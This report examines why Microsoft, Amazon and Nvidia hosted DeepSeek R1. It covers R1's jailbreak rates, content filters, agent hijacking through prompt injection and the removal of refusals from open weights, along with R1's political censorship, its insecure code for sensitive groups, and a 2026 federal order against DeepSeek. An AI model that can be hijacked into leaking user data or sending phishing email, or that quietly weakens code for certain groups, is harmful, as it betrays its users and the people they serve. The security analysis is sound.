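DeepSeek takes no part in running a hosted copy, so using one doesn't expose user data to the company. But an attacker who hijacks an agent built on the model can still make it give away its user's data, wherever the model runs.

None of these testers reported checking R1 for harmful answers behind Azure's or Amazon's filter. The closest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which tested jailbreaks for its paper on R1. R1 by itself gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of harmful requests, and to 85.9% when DeepSeek added jailbreaks. With the content filter from DeepSeek's own service, which the company calls a risk control system, R1's rejection rate under jailbreaks was 79.8%. DeepSeek advised developers who use open-weight models to add a comparable filter.

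A good filter can therefore stop most jailbreaks that would work on R1 alone. Azure's may not do as well as DeepSeek's, since DeepSeek designed both its own filter and the test. For example, a request for a phishing email or a false news story does not fit neatly into any of the categories that Microsoft lists for its OpenAI filters. CAISI cautioned in 2026 that tests of DeepSeek's models through other companies' cloud services might give different results from its own, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

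A filter on Azure also protects only people who use R1 through Azure. People who run the weights themselves can remove the model's refusals altogether, as CAISI noted of open-weight models in general.

Hosting R1 on another company's platform does not remove its political bias, because the bias is in the weights. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models did not treat as harmful. In 97.3% of cases, R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of refusing, and filters for hate or violence are not designed to block such answers. The researchers sent the same prompts through Microsoft's Azure to DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and V3 censored 13.4% of them. This shows that a DeepSeek model hosted by Microsoft still repeated the Chinese government's positions, although 13.4% is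 not the rate for political questions in general, because the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 censored.

Retraining works better than filtering here, as Microsoft found with MAI-DS-R1. Perplexity's retrained version of R1, R1-1776, censored none of the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues had collected. But in 58% of cases, GPT-4.1 rated R1-1776's answer less accurate than the one the researchers had obtained by jailbreaking the original R1.

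Many of Amazon's customers probably used the distilled models, which Naseh and colleagues found censored at most 0.3% of the prompts. But CrowdStrike found that the distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters had much the same tendency as R1 to write insecure code for politically sensitive groups, and often a stronger one. A customer who tested a distilled model with questions about Tiananmen Square could easily have concluded that the political training was gone.

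Content filters are of little use against insecure code because they search for material such as violence or hate, not for flaws such as a missing password check. In one of CrowdStrike's tests, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur community group but let anyone open the administrator's page without logging in. The customer has to find such mistakes by reviewing and testing the code, and CrowdStrike advised companies to test coding assistants in the setting where they will use them.

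Azure's default settings may have stopped some agent hijacking attacks on R1, because hijacking is a form of prompt injection, which Microsoft's filters try to detect. CAISI ran its tests without a platform's filter, so they do not show how many. The danger also depends on what the customer allows the model to do. An R1 chatbot that can only answer questions cannot send a phishing email, but an agent with access to a company's email can do real damage if it follows an attacker's instructions even once.

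## Why did the companies host R1, and did that mean they judged it safe?

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia gave commercial reasons for hosting R1. They said that customers wanted it, that it was capable for its price, and that a good platform offers many models. They mentioned safety to offer reassurance or recommendations, but never gave it as the reason for hosting the model.

### The reasons they gave

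Asha Sharma, the corporate vice president who announced Microsoft's listing, repeated DeepSeek's case for R1. She wrote that its power and low cost would let more people use state-of-the-art AI without investing heavily, according to BGR's *Microsoft Just Added DeepSeek R1 To Azure AI Foundry And GitHub*. She also described R1 as available on "a trusted, scalable, and enterprise-ready platform", a phrase that describes Azure rather than the model.

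On Microsoft's earnings call the same day, Nadella said he expected AI to get cheaper as language models became more interchangeable, and thought this would increase demand, as Foley reported in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025). Microsoft had committed $80 billion to data centres and related infrastructure for the year to June 2025, and gave no sign of cutting back. On this view, a cheap, capable model was welcome because customers who ran it on Azure would help fill those data centres.

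Matt Garman, the head of AWS, wrote on LinkedIn that Amazon wanted customers to "get started with emerging and popular models right away". He added that "no single model is right for every use case" and that customers could test the latest models and pick the best for their needs. An unnamed executive at one of Amazon's partner companies told CRN that "Amazon will host the hottest AI models in the market". Garman's reasons would apply to any popular model, and he left customers to evaluate the models themselves.

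In Nvidia's announcement, Pounds used R1 to argue for more processors. He called it "a perfect example" of test-time scaling, in which a model gives better answers by spending more computation on each one. Suppose a model needs 300 tokens to answer a question directly and 3,000 if it reasons first. At 3,872 tokens per second, the top speed Nvidia gave, a server could produce about 13 direct answers a second or 1.3 reasoned ones. A business would therefore need ten times as many servers to give reasoned answers to the same number of users.

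### What they stood to gain

The companies also had interests that they did not offer as reasons. These are inferences from how each company makes its money.

Cloud companies rent out computers, and R1 needs powerful ones. Because the licence was free, Microsoft and Amazon did not have to pay DeepSeek for the answers they sold. If either had refused to list R1, its customers could have gone to the other. AI was already important to Microsoft's cloud business. According to Foley, Azure and Microsoft's other cloud services grew by 31% in the last quarter of 2024, and AI services accounted for 13 of those percentage points.

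R1 also made Microsoft slightly less dependent on OpenAI, whose models powered most of its Copilot assistants. OpenAI was a major customer too, and Microsoft attributed much of that quarter's 67% rise in commercial bookings to a new commitment from OpenAI, alongside commitments from other customers. Relying so heavily on one partner gave Microsoft good reason to want alternatives, even though it had invested in OpenAI.

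Nvidia had the most urgent motive. On Monday 27 January 2025, its shares fell by 17%, which cut its market value by about $600 billion. DeepSeek's reported training cost of less than $6 million had led investors to wonder whether AI companies would keep buying so many expensive processors. Three days after the fall, Nvidia announced that models like R1 would need large numbers of processors. The timing was probably not a coincidence, though Nvidia's technical point was sound.

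DeepSeek was already an Nvidia customer. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support and had proposed "offering DeepSeek as an NVIDIA NIM". The support helped DeepSeek get more out of Nvidia's H800 processors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Moolenaar also pointed out that Nvidia had used R1 to write some of the low-level programs that run on its processors, so its engineers evidently found the model useful.

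Moolenaar, a critic of Nvidia's business in China, was concerned that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military. He complained that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said "we don't have to worry". Huang's remark was part of that dispute about the military, so it isn't evidence that he considered R1's answers safe.

### The dispute over OpenAI's data

Microsoft listed R1 while it was reportedly investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had taken data from OpenAI. Foley reported that, on the day of the listing, Microsoft and OpenAI claimed DeepSeek might have copied ChatGPT's output since the previous autumn. She noted that OpenAI was also facing lawsuits for allegedly copying other companies' material to train ChatGPT.

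OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's answers without permission. The alleged copying was a form of distillation, the method DeepSeek used to make its smaller models from R1.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency made a broader accusation that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). That start date fits what Microsoft and OpenAI had alleged, but it does not show how much of the material, if any, went into R1.

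The dispute was mainly about ownership, but it has some bearing on safety. Anthropic, which accused DeepSeek of distilling Anthropic's models, argued in February 2026 that foreign labs that illicitly distill models "can remove safeguards", TechRadar reported. A model trained to imitate another's useful answers does not necessarily learn when to refuse. However, Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and its argument does not establish that distillation is why R1 refused so little.

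Microsoft could list R1 while investigating DeepSeek without contradicting itself, since it had not yet proved anything and the model was already public. But the listing was little evidence of how DeepSeek had behaved, because Microsoft was willing to sell access to R1 before it knew whether DeepSeek had built it partly with data from Microsoft's own partner.

### Three readings of the listings

The listings are open to three main interpretations:

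- The companies judged R1 safe.
- They judged that filters and American hosting made its risks manageable.
- They made a commercial choice and left safety to their customers.

A company can want to sell a model and also believe it is safe, so evidence of a commercial motive does not show whether the companies judged R1 safe. Each company's actions after the bad test results, and the protections it took responsibility for, are better evidence.

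Little evidence suggests that any of the companies judged R1 safe. Microsoft came closest when it announced "rigorous" testing, but it later warned customers that R1 was less aligned than other models and kept selling it. Amazon launched its managed version more than five weeks after Cisco published its test of R1. Nvidia never claimed to have tested R1's answers. Even if the companies thought R1 was safe in January, they evidently did not have to keep believing that to continue offering it.

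Microsoft's conduct fits the view that the risks were manageable. It turned on a content filter by default, labelled the listing a preview and later made a retrained version. It could also argue that refusing to host R1 would have stopped almost nobody from using it, because the weights were public and anyone could use DeepSeek's app. A business that used R1 through Azure was better protected than one that used the app or ran the weights without a filter.

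This is a good argument about deliberate misuse, because a criminal had easier ways to get R1, but it is weaker for ordinary businesses. Many of them would not have sent data to China or bought an eight-processor server, so Azure gave them a practical way to offer R1 to their own customers. Whether that was safe depended on the filter, which Microsoft let businesses switch off. Microsoft may have believed that it had the risks under control, but it published no test of R1 with the filter on, so businesses had no way to check.

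Amazon ran the managed model in the United States and protected customers' data by default, but it let customers decide whether to filter harmful answers. There is a reasonable case for giving them that choice, since a hospital may need R1 to discuss drug overdoses while a maker of children's games would want to block the subject, and each knows its users better than Amazon does. Even so, Amazon could have turned on a basic filter for every customer and let them adjust it, as Microsoft did. On harmful answers, Amazon's listing is best understood as a commercial choice that left safety to the customer.

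That description fits Nvidia even better, because it asked developers to check the model themselves and offered a download that gave them full control of R1. Nvidia was selling the means to run a model, much as it sells processors, and took little responsibility for what the model wrote. Hardware and software suppliers commonly take this position, but it involves no judgment that R1 was safe.

### Did R1 meet a different standard?

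R1 probably went through much the same checks as other open-weight models. Microsoft told customers that its checks on R1 were similar to those for other models in its catalogue, which already held more than 1,800. One team testing a model each working week would have needed almost 35 years to get through them all. Many entries are variants of the same model, and Microsoft has more than one team, but it could hardly have tested them all thoroughly by hand. R1 may have received more attention than most, since Microsoft's senior leaders were pushing for it.

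Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's jailbreaking test, and both Microsoft and Amazon offered Llama models. If the companies had rejected R1 only because it was easy to jailbreak, they would have had trouble explaining why they kept Llama.

Amazon's arrangement was also general, since Guardrails is an optional extra for Bedrock's models that Amazon did not devise for DeepSeek. Nvidia used the same notice for R1 and a later DeepSeek model, stating that it did not own or develop the model. None of the three companies has published a minimum safety score for listing a model, so outsiders cannot tell whether R1 met a standard safety requirement or whether there was one.

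The standard seems to have been lower than the one Microsoft described for Copilot, which involved two review boards. Microsoft puts its own name on Copilot, while its catalogue offers other companies' models to businesses that are supposed to do some of the checking.

### The federal order

The US government restricted its own use of DeepSeek only gradually. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was having Anthropic labelled a supply chain risk, while DeepSeek had no such label, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026). In June, TechRadar reported that the White House had held off blacklisting DeepSeek over its alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, to avoid raising tensions. These decisions did not rank the models by safety.

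On 20 October 2026 the government published an order from the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, against the use of DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies. Mullin had issued it months earlier under a 2018 law about security risks in government purchasing. Bot Mutiny gives the date as 24 July, but Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates his letter to 26 June.

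Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already have, or seek an exception. They have 60 days from the order's issue to apply for one, and must show a "compelling justification", such as harm to essential work. If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. The order does not cover national security systems.

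Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's servers were in China, where authorities have broad powers to access private companies' systems. He warned that prompts from government employees could give China useful intelligence. He also cited security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app and wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Johnson observed that some of his privacy concerns could apply equally to American models.

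### Does the order cover hosted copies?

The order almost certainly covers R1 on Azure or Bedrock when the customer is a federal civilian agency. Bot Mutiny quotes it as applying to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", in addition to DeepSeek's own products. Hosted R1 is still DeepSeek's model, and Microsoft or Amazon supplies it as a service, so an agency would have difficulty arguing that it falls under neither description. A contractor's chatbot built on R1 is even more clearly covered.

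The scope of the word "implementations" is not entirely clear. It probably includes a retrained model such as Perplexity's R1-1776, because that model was developed from R1. An agency is much less likely to have to give up Azure because the catalogue contains DeepSeek models it does not use. Blocking those models and keeping the rest of the service would be the sensible course.

The order therefore covers more than its main reasons support. An agency using R1 on Amazon's American servers would not send its prompts to China or be exposed to flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Only the warning about the models themselves clearly applies to a hosted copy. Mullin worded that warning tentatively, and a platform's security scan might find malware in a model's files.

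There is still a practical argument for a broad rule, because an agency may not know which model a product uses or where the supplier runs it. Removing everything made with DeepSeek is simpler than inspecting each product, though it also removes some that do not carry the risk Mullin described most fully.

The government's objections overlap little with those of the safety testers. Bot Mutiny and Johnson report that Mullin was concerned about data, espionage and software security, and neither mentions R1's willingness to answer harmful requests. The order is thus a judgment that DeepSeek is an unacceptable supplier to the government. It is not evidence for or against Microsoft's view that filters can make R1's answers safe enough.

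The order also didn't require the platforms to remove DeepSeek models for everyone else. Private businesses and individuals can still use them, as The Korea Times reported in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Johnson's report includes no comment from Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia. Amazon began retiring R1 after the order was issued but before it was published. However, the company was also retiring other developers' models, so the order is probably not the reason.

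China objected the day after the news broke. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of "overstretching" national security and said China would protect its companies' rights, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and threatened "all necessary measures" against actions that cause China substantive harm, according to Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026). The timing was delicate because Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November, according to Chan's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Chan's request for comment.

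### Why American companies kept choosing Chinese models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They had asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

The committees found that companies chose Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also concluded that the United States had no open-weight competitor at the price and performance customers wanted. This largely supports what Sharma and Garman had said in January 2025. Customer demand lasted well beyond the initial excitement about R1.

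But the committees saw danger in that demand. They compared Chinese AI to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees thought models could be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. A buyer could not tell from the name R1-1776, for example, that the model came from DeepSeek's.

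They also warned that Chinese developers could use low prices to make customers dependent and then tighten their terms. Some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This is less of a problem with R1 itself, because its MIT licence lets companies keep using and altering the copies they have. It matters more to a business that adopts R1 expecting every later DeepSeek model to come with equally permissive terms.

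On security, the committees found that Chinese models could behave differently from American ones in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, a platform's automated test before listing may miss the problem, and so may a customer's similar test. CrowdStrike, for example, found that R1 wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned certain political subjects, which few businesses would think to include when testing a programming assistant.

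The committees also cited public reports that an attacker had used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. If the attacker ran the weights on a private computer, Microsoft's and Amazon's decisions about filters would not have affected the attack.
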